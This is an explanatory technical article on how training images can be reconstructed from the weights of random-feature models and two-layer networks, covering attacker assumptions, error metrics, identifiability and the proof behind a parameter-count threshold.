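# Recovering training data from the weights of random-feature and two-layer models

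## The models, the attacker and what counts as recovery

A data reconstruction attack uses a trained machine-learning model to compute approximate copies of its training inputs. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model on 100 small colour photographs of frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They then reconstructed all 100 photographs from the model's output weights and the fixed random numbers inside it, and the copies look the same as the originals.

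Organisations often release a model but keep its training data private, assuming that the weights reveal little about it. For most networks in use, nobody has proved when this assumption fails. Random-feature models and two-layer networks are simple enough for such proofs.

### Two models

An input x is a list of d numbers. For a CIFAR-10 photograph d is 3,072, one number for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. A random-feature model first multiplies x by a matrix V with p rows and d columns. The entries of V come from a random number generator (independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1/d), and training never touches them. The model then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation, to each of the p results. A common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list of p numbers, φ(Vx), is the feature vector of x, and the output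 is a weighted sum of its entries:

f(x) = φ(Vx) · θ

Training changes only the p weights in θ. Each row of V, together with its activation, is one hidden neuron, so with a single output the width m equals p. Theorists usually rescale every input to length √d so that each entry of Vx has variance 1 in any dimension.

A two-layer network has the same form, f(x) = φ(Wx) · θ, but training changes the first-layer matrix W as well as θ. With m hidden neurons, one output and no bias terms, it has m(d + 1) trained parameters, nearly all of them in W.

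```
Random-feature model
  x → V  (random, never trained, published)
    → φ  (fixed, published)
    → θ  (trained from zero, published)
    → f(x)

Two-layer network
  x → W  (random at the start, then trained; final values published)
    → φ  (fixed, published)
    → θ  (random at the start, then trained; final values published)
    → f(x)
```

### Fitting the labels with the smallest weights

The feature vectors of the n training inputs form the rows of a matrix Φ, and their labels, say −1 for a frog and +1 for a truck, form a vector y. Fitting every label exactly, called interpolation, means solving Φθ = y, a system of n equations in p unknowns. When p < n, there is in general no solution. When p > n, the model is overparameterised relative to n, and there are infinitely many solutions provided the feature vectors are linearly independent. The model may still have far fewer than dn parameters,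 where dn is the total count of numbers in the training inputs. For the 100 photographs, n is 100 and dn is 307,200.

Among the infinitely many solutions, gradient descent on the square loss arrives at a particular one if it starts from θ = 0. The gradient of the squared error on a training point is a multiple of that point's feature vector, so every step adds to θ some weighted sum of the training feature vectors. Only one weighted sum of them fits all the labels, and it is also the shortest vector that does so. This is the minimum-norm interpolator:

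θ* = Φ⁺y = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y

Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) gives the longer expression for p > n. This expression requires ΦΦᵀ to be invertible.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a model with two parameters is trained on one point, with feature vector (3, 4) and label 5. Any weights on the line 3θ₁ + 4θ₂ = 5 fit the label, including (5/3, 0). Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points in the same direction as the feature vector.

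Random-feature models, whose first layer is random, are useful to study because the number of parameters, p, can vary while the data stay fixed. In ordinary linear regression the number of parameters equals d, so nobody can enlarge the model without changing the data. With a random-feature model, a researcher can keep the same 100 photographs, add rows to V, and observe what happens as p passes first n and then dn. The model is also easier to analyse because θ* has a closed formula and the rows of V are independent, which lets standard results on sums of independent random variables apply. It still captures effects of overparameterisation. Iurada and colleagues note that it reproduces double descent, in which test error rises as p approaches n and falls again beyond it.

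The drawback of keeping W fixed is that the features never adapt to the data. In a two-layer network, W changes during training, so the feature vectors change too, and the formula above no longer describes the trained weights. A theorem about random features is therefore a guide to what to look for in a two-layer network, but its conclusions still have to be checked there.

### What the attacker holds

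Reconstruction from these models assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the architecture and every trained weight, which for a random-feature model includes V. Query (black-box) access is weaker, since the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

White-box access is plausible. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, point out that developers increasingly publish their models online, and that a determined attacker can reverse-engineer a model shipped inside a product. Query access may sometimes be enough. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, suggest that an attacker could first copy the weights through queries, which other researchers have done for certain networks, and then reconstruct the data from the copy.

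The attacks differ in what else they require.

| Attack | Initial weights | Number of training points n | Labels | Prior knowledge of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iurada and colleagues, random features | Zero | Exact, or an estimate | Not needed | Length √d |
| Iurada and colleagues, two-layer network | Last layer only | Exact, or an estimate | Not needed | Length √d |
| Tansley and colleagues, general form | Needed, to compute the change in the weights | Exact | Not needed | Length √d |
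| Haim and colleagues | Not needed | Upper bound | Not needed | Optional; pixel range for images |

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker knows the initial weights. For a random-feature model trained from zero, the attacker already knows them. But the attack on a two-layer network uses the difference between the final and initial weights, and a developer who publishes a model has no particular reason to publish its initial weights. Balle and colleagues list ways an attacker could still learn them: a public training script may have a hard-coded random seed, or a private model may have been fine-tuned from a public one, whose weights are then the initial weights.

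The attacker does not need the labels because θ* is a weighted sum of training feature vectors, and the labels enter only through its coefficients, which the attacker can solve for along with the inputs. Haim and colleagues, who attack binary classifiers, use labels in their equations but choose them themselves. They create at least 2n candidate inputs and assign half to each class, so that each class has enough candidates however the true labels are split.

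The attacker does not even need to know n, the number of training examples. Iurada and colleagues attacked a random-feature model trained on 50 photographs while searching for 60. Fifty of the results matched the training photographs and the other ten were duplicates. When they searched for too few, the results were blends of several photographs. An attacker can therefore raise the number of candidates until the first duplicate appears, at least in the regime where the attack works (here p was 10dn).

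### Four results on one set of faces

Suppose a company trains a face recogniser on several photographs of each employee, with one output class per person. Four different things can then be true of the model, and people conflate them by using words like "memorisation" and "leakage".

The model may fit its labels, meaning that it outputs the right name for every training photograph. This requires only about as many parameters as there are photographs, and it does not by itself give anyone a way to produce any of those photographs.

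An attacker may produce a class prototype, which is an average of the features that characterise a class. In model inversion, the attacker picks an employee, starts from an arbitrary image, and adjusts its pixels until the model assigns it that employee's name with high confidence. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that the result can look like a stolen photograph because every picture in the class shows the same person. The average is therefore recognisable as that person, though it matches no training photograph. When the researchers inverted a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a class holds many different aeroplanes or dogs, the images showed no recognisable object.

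Sometimes the prototype does not resemble the person, so a classifier's confidence is poor evidence that a face has leaked. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected inverted images that a face recogniser had classified as the target although they did not show the target's face. Such attacks are usually scored by a second recogniser trained on the same private photographs, and this one classified 89% of the images as the target. The rate was below 1% for ordinary photographs of unrelated people, each with a randomly assigned name.

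Membership inference differs from recovery in that the attacker already has a photograph and wants to know whether the company trained on it. The answer is one bit, which Shokri and colleagues obtained using only queries to the model. That bit can still do harm. For example, if everyone in a training set has a certain disease, learning that someone is in the set reveals their diagnosis.

In reconstruction, the attacker starts without the photograph and recovers it, including its specific pose, lighting and background. Balle and colleagues describe a case where reconstruction matters and membership does not, because the model is trained on pictures that people shared privately on a social network whose user list is public.

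Reconstruction is a stronger result than membership inference, since an attacker who has accurate copies of the training photographs can check whether a given one is among them. Getting from membership inference to reconstruction is harder. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. A perfect membership test would solve the search if the attacker could run it on every possible image, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images at CIFAR-10's size, with 256 levels for each colour in each pixel. The search becomes manageable in special settings. For example, *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a sufficiently precise membership test yields reconstruction when the attacker has designed the family of data distributions.

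### Measuring the distance to the truth

A researcher who ran the training has the originals and can compare. The comparison first needs a decision about which reconstruction goes with which original, because an attack returns its results in no particular order. Iurada and colleagues use the one-to-one matching that makes the total distance smallest, which a standard procedure, the Hungarian method, finds in polynomial time. With the reconstructions x̂ᵢ renumbered to fit that matching, the reconstruction error is

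ρ = (1 / (n√d)) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖

An error of zero means perfect recovery. Dividing by √d, the length of each input, makes the error comparable across dimensions. Two unrelated random inputs of that length are nearly perpendicular when d is large, so the distance between them is about √(2d), and an attack that returned noise would score about 1.4. A successful attack scores far below 1. With ReLU, the attack may return an image with its sign flipped, like a photographic negative, so the researchers score each reconstruction with whichever sign fits better.

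The matching has to be one-to-one. If each reconstruction were matched to its nearest original, an attack that returned one good copy n times would score very well. Wen and colleagues found something close to this when they ran DeepDream, an inversion method, against recognisers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 faces, the attack improved when judged only by the average similarity between a reconstruction and its nearest training face, which rose from 0.079 to 0.346. But the share of training faces that were nearest to any reconstruction fell from 100% to 7%.

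Those similarities are values of SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. It equals 1 for identical images. Researchers use it because pixel distance is a poor measure of the differences people see. A slight change in overall brightness, for example, alters every pixel value but hardly changes how the picture looks. Haim and colleagues score each training image by the SSIM of its best reconstruction and treat values above about 0.4 as good.

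They ran the attack 100 times with 2n candidates each time, which makes 100,000 candidates for 500 training images, and then used the training images themselves to find the best ones. This is a fair way to show that the weights contain the information, but it doesn't show that an attacker could identify the good candidates. For this reason, Wen and colleagues argue that any selection must happen without the original images.

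No formula determines how close a reconstruction must be to the original to count as recovery. Balle and colleagues call the threshold a policy question that depends on the application. If an attacker recovers a legible car number plate against a garbled background, for example, the error over the whole image may be large, but the owner has still lost some privacy.

### Why a low attack loss proves little

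Without the original inputs, an attacker can't compute the reconstruction error or the SSIM, but can compute the attack loss, which measures how poorly a set of candidate inputs accounts for the published weights. For a random-feature model, this loss is the squared distance from θ* to the nearest weighted sum of the candidates' feature vectors. The attacker adjusts the candidates until the loss is close to zero.

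The true training set has zero or near-zero loss by construction, but *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes, for attacks on trained classifiers, that this does not guarantee that other datasets have a higher loss. For example, a straight line fitted to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) is y = x, and any other two points on that line give the same fit. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) uses a similar toy case to argue that reconstruction can fail because of the model itself, in which case a better attack would not help.

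In random-feature models too, a low loss does not mean the training data has been recovered, though the reason is less obvious. When p is at most n, the feature vectors of almost any n inputs span the whole p-dimensional space. Every possible θ is then a weighted sum of them, so the loss is zero whether the inputs are photographs or noise. Raising p above n removes this trivial solution but not the problem. Iurada and colleagues ran their optimisation until the loss was about one ten-millionth of the squared length of θ* at every model size, but on the 100 photographs, the recovered images were still wrong until p reached the order of dn.

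A two-layer network can mislead an attacker in the same way. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, trained one of width 1,000 on 500 random points from a sphere in 784 dimensions and attacked it from starting guesses at various distances from the centre. The final losses all lay between 330 and 332, but the distance from the best five reconstructions to the training points varied widely, and it grew as the starting guesses moved away from the true sphere. Since the losses were not zero, no run had solved the equations exactly, and all had stopped about equally far from doing so. An attacker could hardly have used the loss to pick out the runs with the most accurate reconstructions.

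A low loss is evidence of recovery only if there is also reason to think the data are identifiable, meaning that no substantially different dataset satisfies the same equations.

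## Why trained weights contain the training inputs

The equations that link a dataset to a trained model come from the way gradient descent builds up the weights. With the square loss and step size η, one step adds this to the weights:

η · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ)

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, a list of p numbers that give the rate at which the output on xᵢ changes as each weight changes. So every step adds to the weights a weighted sum of n gradients, one per training point, and each coefficient is proportional to the model's current error on that point.

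Over a whole run, the sum gains new terms at every step because the gradients change whenever the weights do. A million steps on 500 photographs would give 500 million different vectors, most of them evaluated at intermediate weights that the attacker never sees. The attacks apply when the sum reduces, exactly or approximately, to n terms, one per training example.

### Random features

In a random-feature model the gradient of the output is just the feature vector φ(Vx), which stays the same throughout training, so the minimum-norm interpolator is a sum of only n terms:

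θ* = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(Vxᵢ)

The coefficient αᵢ is η times the sum of the errors the model made on point i during training. The minimum-norm formula α = (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y gives all the coefficients at once. In the earlier example with feature vector (3, 4) and label 5, ΦΦᵀ is 25, so α is 0.2.

If some αᵢ is zero, θ* is a weighted sum of the other points' feature vectors and fits their labels, so training without xᵢ would have produced the same weights. No attack on the weights could then recover xᵢ. This happens only when a model trained on the other points outputs exactly yᵢ for xᵢ.

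### Very wide networks

From here on, θ stands for the list of all trained weights in a network, and a for the output weights of a two-layer network.

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the limit of very wide networks, each weight moves so little during training that the gradients hardly change. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, use the resulting approximation:

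f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

This is a random-feature model with ∇f(x; θ₀) as the feature vector and the change in the weights, Δθ = θ − θ₀, as the trained part. The change starts at zero, so the same argument gives

Δθ = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

The coefficients have the same formula as before, except that the initial network's outputs are subtracted from the labels. An attacker has to know θ₀ to use this equation.

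In a two-layer network, the gradient's entry for output weight aⱼ is φ(wⱼ · x), where wⱼ is row j of W. Its entries for wⱼ are aⱼ φ′(wⱼ · x) x, which is the input multiplied by a number. Training therefore changes each row of W by a weighted sum of training inputs. Tansley and colleagues point out that this holds at any width, provided training uses no weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights). Outside the NTK regime, though, the coefficients in this sum depend on the whole history of training.

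Iurada et al. and Tansley et al. attack networks of ordinary width by combining the change in the weights with gradients at the final weights. This makes the equation only approximate, because the gradients were different earlier in training.

### Classifiers

A classifier trained with the logistic loss never reaches zero loss, so its weights keep growing and only their direction settles. The initial weights become a negligible part of the total. For certain networks, a theorem on margin maximisation shows that the limiting direction, suitably scaled, satisfies

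θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and coefficients λᵢ that are never negative. Only margin points can have a positive λᵢ. This is the equation that Haim and colleagues use. The gradients are at the final weights, so the attacker doesn't need θ₀.

Weight decay leads to nearly the same equation by a much shorter route, which Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, use for losses other than the logistic. Suppose training minimises Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + (c/2)‖θ‖², where ℓ is any differentiable loss and c sets the strength of the decay. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

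θ = −(1/c) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on xᵢ. A point that the model fits almost perfectly has ℓ′ᵢ near zero under the square loss, so it contributes little. This agrees with what Buzaglo and colleagues saw in their experiments: training images with a higher loss were easier to reconstruct.

| Setting | What the sum equals | Vector for each training point | Coefficients |
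|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, trained from zero | Final weights | Feature vector | Any sign |
| NTK regime, square loss | Change in the weights | Gradient at the initial weights | Any sign |
| Classifier, logistic loss | Final weights, up to scale | Label times gradient at the final weights | Positive or zero; zero off the margin |
| Any differentiable loss with weight decay | Final weights | Gradient at the final weights | Proportional to −ℓ′ᵢ |

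### From the equation to an attack

The attacker can compute the vector for any input, but doesn't know the inputs or the coefficients. The obvious move is to guess both and improve the guess. *Data Reconstruction* puts the various attacks in a single form:

L(x̂, α̂) = ‖θ − Σᵢ α̂ᵢ g(x̂ᵢ)‖²

Here g(x) is whichever vector the setting calls for, and θ stands for the weights or their change.

The attacker doesn't have to search for the coefficients. For fixed candidates, L is a quadratic function of α̂, so finding the best coefficients is ordinary least squares. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the vectors g(x̂ᵢ). Setting the derivative of L to zero gives GGᵀα̂ = Gθ, and substituting the solution back into L leaves

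L(x̂) = ‖θ − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹Gθ‖² = ‖P⊥θ‖²

P⊥ projects onto the orthogonal complement of the span of the candidates' vectors, which removes the part of θ that is a weighted sum of those vectors. For random features, this is the attack loss described earlier.

In the two-parameter example, θ is (0.6, 0.8). For a candidate with feature vector (1, 0), the best coefficient is 0.6, which leaves (0, 0.8) and a loss of 0.64. A candidate with feature vector (3, 4) has a loss of zero with a coefficient of 0.2, and one with feature vector (6, 8) also has a loss of zero, with a coefficient of 0.1.

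In a ReLU model without biases, doubling an input doubles its whole feature vector, and halving that vector's coefficient cancels the change. The weights therefore contain no information about the lengths of the inputs, so the attacker has to know them beforehand.

The search itself is short to describe:

1. Start from n random inputs.
2. Compute their vectors and the loss ‖P⊥θ‖².
3. Move every input a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
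4. Rescale every input to length √d and return to step 2.

For a random-feature model and 100 candidates, each pass involves a system of only 100 equations. But in an attack on all the weights of a larger network, with 4 million weights and 500 candidates, G has 2 billion entries. Tansley and colleagues avoid storing G by solving for the coefficients with the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of G and its transpose with vectors.

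Haim and colleagues adjust the coefficients along with the inputs and add a penalty for negative coefficients. Their coefficients must not be negative, so they don't use a projection, which would allow either sign.

### Counting equations and unknowns

The weighted-sum equation is a system of p equations, one for each weight. Each training point adds d unknown coordinates and one unknown coefficient, so there are n(d + 1) unknowns. Fixing the length of every input removes n of them, leaving dn. Haim and colleagues give this count as an intuitive reason to expect that the weights contain enough information to recover the training data.

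One of their networks has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, biases in the first layer only, and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs as training data.

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 3,072 × 1,000 | 3,072,000 |
| First-layer biases | | 1,000 |
| Second-layer weights | 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Output weights | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| **Equations** | | **4,074,000** |
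| **Unknowns** | 500 × 3,073 | **1,536,500** |

There are about 2.7 equations for every unknown. The attack searches for 1,000 candidates, twice the number of photographs. This raises the number of unknowns to 3,073,000, which is still fewer than the number of equations. By this count, the equations could determine at most 1,325 photographs.

Experiments partly agree with the count. Buzaglo and colleagues varied the width of such networks, keeping both hidden layers the same width. Ten photographs give 30,730 unknowns, and the number of equations reaches that total at a width of about 10. The attack recovered all ten from networks wider than 10 when training used the logistic loss, and from networks wider than 50 when it used the square loss. With 500 photographs, however, it recovered at most 8% even at width 1,000, where the count is as favourable as in the table.

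This shortfall shows that a favourable count is far from enough for an attack to succeed, but it doesn't refute the count. The attack may have failed to find a solution that exists, training may have stopped before the equation held accurately, and in a classifier the points off the margin don't enter the equation.

When there are fewer equations than unknowns, an attacker should normally expect to fail, because the inputs can usually shift in some direction without changing the sum. Nonlinear equations can be exceptions. For example, the single equation u² + v² = 0 fixes two real unknowns. Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of unknowns. If the attacker knows that all the inputs lie in a particular r-dimensional subspace, each input has r unknown coordinates instead of d.

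### A network where the count is useless

Having more equations than unknowns helps only if the equations don't repeat one another. *Data Reconstruction* gives the example of a two-layer network with a linear activation, f(x) = a · Wx, where the equations do repeat.

The gradient with respect to aⱼ is now wⱼ · x, and with respect to wⱼ it is aⱼx. Putting these into the equation for classifiers gives, for every neuron j,

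aⱼ = wⱼ · s and wⱼ = aⱼ s, where s = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

With m neurons there are m(d + 1) equations, and a developer can make m as large as they like. But the training data enter all of them only through s, a single list of d numbers. At width 1,000, with 500 photographs, there are exactly twice as many equations as unknowns, but they determine only 3,072 numbers.

It is easy to construct two datasets with the same s. Take two-dimensional inputs and two points in each dataset:

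| Dataset | Input x | Label y | Coefficient λ | λyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | +1 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1) |
| A | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1/2 | (1/2, −1) |
| B | (1, 3) | +1 | 1/4 | (1/4, 3/4) |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3/4 | (3/4, −3/4) |

In both datasets, s = (1, 0). A and B both satisfy all six equations for a network with two neurons, output weights 0.6 and 0.8, and first-layer rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). The network outputs the first coordinate of x, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label on all four points, so every point lies exactly on the margin. With 1,000 neurons, there would be 3,000 equations for the same six unknowns, and A and B would still satisfy all of them.

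An attacker can recover s from this network by dividing any row of W by its output weight. The result is a weighted sum of the inputs in one class minus a weighted sum of the inputs in the other. For photographs, that would be a blend of many images.

Knowing more about the data does not necessarily remove the problem. Iurada and colleagues give a counterexample for random features with a linear activation. The attacker knows the length of every input and the entire span of the training feature vectors, not just θ*, which is one vector in that span. With two training inputs x₁ and x₂, the attacker can replace them with x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁, both rescaled to length √d. The new feature vectors span the same plane, so every projection onto it is unchanged, but the recovered images are a sum and a difference of the originals.

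### What the activation has to do

The number of independent equations is the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the p sums with respect to the n(d + 1) unknowns. If the rank is n(d + 1), every small change to the candidates changes at least one sum, so no other solution lies close by. In the linear network, adding neurons adds rows to the matrix, but the rank never exceeds d.

A nonlinear activation can raise the rank because each neuron then weights the training points differently. In a two-layer network without biases, the equation for row j becomes

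wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ φ′(wⱼ · xᵢ) xᵢ

For ReLU, φ′ is 1 when the neuron is active on xᵢ and 0 when it is not, so each neuron's row of weights sums over a different subset of the points. Suppose one neuron is active on x₁ and x₂, and another only on x₁. Dividing each neuron's row by its output weight gives λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ for the first and λ₁y₁x₁ for the second. The second result is x₁ up to scale, and subtracting it from the first gives x₂ up to scale. The weights contain this information, but a real attacker doesn't know which neurons were active on which points and has to find that out during the search.

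Even with a nonlinear activation, the weights may not determine the training inputs. If two points activate the same ReLU neurons, the network acts linearly on them, and Refael and colleagues show that merging two such points of the same class leaves the ReLU equations satisfied. Using squaring as the activation also fails to determine the inputs.

The training algorithm also matters. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) study Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. In the idealised limit they analyse, the weighted sum of gradients no longer has to equal θ. Its entries only have to be zero for weights below the maximum absolute value and have the right sign for weights at the maximum. For a generic list of weights, this still gives roughly p equations, as many as for ordinary gradient descent. But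 they prove that at the non-degenerate solutions that training approaches, there is at most one equation per margin point, against d + 1 unknowns. In their experiments, networks trained with Adam were also the most resistant to reconstruction.

Comparing p with n(d + 1) is therefore a guide to how large a model must be before full recovery is plausible. Whether recovery is possible at that size depends on how many of the equations are independent. For random features with suitable nonlinear activations, Iurada and colleagues proved that the span of the training feature vectors approximately determines the inputs once p is well above dn.

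## Random features: how many parameters fix the inputs

Iurada and colleagues presented the theorems relating p to dn at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The theorems assume that the attacker knows the span of the n training feature vectors, an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space. This is more information than the published weights contain. The attacker looks for n inputs whose feature vectors span the same subspace.

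The proof that these inputs lie close to the training inputs uses inner products to compare feature vectors. This requires a formula for the inner product in terms of the angle between the corresponding inputs, which Hermite coefficients provide.

### Hermite coefficients

Each entry of Vx has the form v · x, where v is a row of V. Because of the way V and the inputs are scaled, v · x is a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, variance 1) whatever x is. Since the activation always acts on standard Gaussian numbers, it makes sense to split φ into pieces that are uncorrelated for such numbers. The Hermite polynomials are pieces of this kind, one for each degree:

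h₀(z) = 1

h₁(z) = z

h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2

h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6

For a standard Gaussian z, the average of hₖ(z)hₗ(z) is 1 if k = l and 0 otherwise. The Hermite coefficient of order l, written μₗ, is the average of φ(z)hₗ(z), and φ is the sum of the terms μₗhₗ. For example, z³ = 3h₁(z) + √6 h₃(z), so the cubic activation has μ₁ = 3, μ₃ = √6 and no other non-zero coefficients. An odd function has non-zero coefficients only of odd order, and an even function only of even order.

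Now take two inputs x and x′, and let c = x · x′/d, the cosine of the angle between them. The variables v · x and v · x′ have correlation c, and the average of hₖ(v · x)hₗ(v · x′) is cˡ if k = l and 0 otherwise. Summing over the p rows of V gives

φ(Vx) · φ(Vx′) ≈ p(μ₀² + μ₁²c + μ₂²c² + μ₃²c³ + …)

High-order terms shrink quickly as the angle between two inputs grows. At a cosine of 0.1, the linear term is a tenth of its maximum and the cubic term only a thousandth. The nonlinear part of the activation therefore makes the feature vectors of different inputs much closer to perpendicular than the inputs are.

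### The assumptions

The training inputs are independent draws from one distribution, rescaled to length √d. The distribution must be sub-Gaussian with a bound that does not grow with d, meaning that its tails in every direction are no heavier than those of a Gaussian of fixed variance. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition. Two different training inputs are therefore nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most about (log d)/√d. Photographs fit the sub-Gaussian assumption poorly because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a large share of the variation lies in a few directions, such as overall brightness.

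The number of training inputs n is O(d), so it is at most a constant multiple of d as d grows, including when n is fixed. Iurada and colleagues expect the results to extend to larger n.

The number of parameters satisfies p = ω(nd log² d), meaning that p/(nd log² d) grows without limit. This is a much stronger requirement than p > n.

The activation must be nonlinear and Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, and its derivative must also be Lipschitz, which rules out kinks. Its Hermite coefficients must satisfy μ₀ = μ₂ = 0 and μ₁ ≠ 0, and at least one odd-order and one even-order coefficient of order 3 or higher must be non-zero.

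| Activation | Lipschitz derivative | μ₀ = μ₂ = 0 | μ₁ ≠ 0 | Non-zero orders from 3 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, φ(z) = z | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| tanh | Yes | Yes | Yes | Odd |
| ReLU | No | No (0.40 and 0.28) | Yes | Even |
| ReLU + tanh | No | No (0.40 and 0.28) | Yes | Odd and even |
| tanh(z) + cos(2z) − 4e^(−3/2) cos(z) + 3e^(−2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Odd and even |

The last activation in the table is contrived, but it shows that the conditions are compatible. Iurada and colleagues describe ReLU + tanh as satisfying their assumption, but it keeps ReLU's kink and its non-zero μ₀ and μ₂. Their random-feature experiments use only ReLU and ReLU + tanh, and neither meets every condition. The researchers adopted the conditions for mathematical convenience and expect the results to hold more widely.

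### Theorem 1: every candidate is close to a training input

Suppose there are n candidates x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ of length √d, and every training feature vector is a weighted sum of the candidates' feature vectors. Then, under the assumptions above, each candidate x̂ⱼ has a training input xᵢ for which ‖x̂ⱼ − xᵢ‖/√d tends to zero as d grows. The probability that this fails shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d.

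The number of candidates has to be exactly n, because with one more, the n training inputs together with any image would satisfy the hypothesis. In the experiment where the attack searched for 60 photographs, it found all 50 training photographs and returned ten duplicates. Fifty correct photographs and ten images of noise would also have had zero loss, so the equations did not require the duplicates and the search must have favoured them.

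The proof begins with the two spans. For p this large, the training feature vectors are linearly independent, so they span n dimensions. The n candidates' feature vectors span at most n dimensions, and by hypothesis their span contains all the training feature vectors. The two spans are therefore equal, and every candidate's feature vector is a weighted sum of training feature vectors:

φ(Vx̂) = Σᵢ bᵢ φ(Vxᵢ)

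What remains is to show that a single candidate x̂ can satisfy this equation only if it lies close to one of the xᵢ.

The next step removes the linear part of the activation. Let φ̃(z) = φ(z) − μ₁z, which has only Hermite coefficients of order 3 and above, and let M = μ₃² + μ₄² + … be the sum of their squares. Then

φ̃(Vx) · φ(Vx′) ≈ p(μ₃²c³ + μ₄²c⁴ + …)

When x and x′ are the same input, this equals about pM. For two different training inputs, c is of order 1/√d up to logarithms, so the product is of order p/d^(3/2). It would be of order p/√d if the linear part had not been removed. Each training input has n − 1 such products with the others. When n is comparable to d, the square root of the sum of their squares is about p/d, but with the linear part it would be of order p.

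Taking the inner product of both sides of the expansion with φ̃(Vxᵢ) therefore picks out the single coefficient bᵢ. Taking it with φ̃(Vx̂) instead, and substituting those coefficients, gives the sum of their squares:

φ̃(Vxᵢ) · φ̃(Vx̂)/p ≈ M bᵢ

Σᵢ bᵢ² ≈ 1

In both cases the error is at most of order √(dn/p) log d, plus terms that vanish as d grows.

### Where d and n enter the condition

These approximations would be routine for an input chosen before V is drawn. Each inner product is a sum of p independent terms, so it typically differs from its average by about √p, and the probability that it differs by t times as much falls roughly like e^(−t²). But the attacker chooses x̂ after seeing V and might choose an unusual input for which the approximation is poor. The proof therefore requires the approximation to hold at every point of the sphere at once.

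Iurada and colleagues do this with a net, a finite set of points such that every point of the sphere is very close to one of them. Their net has spacing √d/d² and at most (3d²)^d points, a number whose logarithm is about 2d log d. They allow departures with t = √d log d, so the probability of failure at any one point is about e^(−d log² d). This is still negligible when multiplied by the number of points, so the approximation almost certainly holds at all of them. Because the features change smoothly with the input, the approximation extends from the net to the whole sphere.

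An inner product with one training input can now be wrong by about √(pd) log d, or √(d/p) log d as a fraction of p. The expansion of φ(Vx̂) involves n training inputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds their combined error by √n times this fraction, or √(dn/p) log d. The bound tends to zero exactly when p grows faster than nd log² d. The factor d comes from the dimension of the sphere, and the factor n from the number of terms in the expansion.

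### Why a blend of inputs fails

Let cᵢ be the cosine between x̂ and xᵢ. Taking the inner product of the expansion with φ̃(Vx̂) and applying the Hermite formula directly gives

M ≈ Σₗ μₗ² Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢˡ, with l = 3, 4, …

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σᵢ bᵢcᵢˡ is at most √(Σᵢ bᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ cᵢ²ˡ), and the first factor is close to 1. Let C be the largest of the |cᵢ|. The training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the squares of the sizeable cosines add up to at most about 1. The second factor is therefore at most about Cˡ⁻¹, which is no more than C² for l ≥ 3. Together, these bounds give M ≤ C²M plus a small error. Since C cannot exceed 1, it must be close to 1, and x̂ must point along one of the training inputs or directly away from it.

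Suppose, for example, that x̂ is an equal blend of two perpendicular training inputs, x̂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both cosines are 0.71. For the cubic term, the square root of c₁⁶ + c₂⁶ is 0.5, so the blend can account for at most half of what the equation requires. This maximum fraction is smaller for higher-order terms and for blends of more inputs. For an equal blend of 100 perpendicular inputs, the cubic term reaches at most a hundredth of the required amount.

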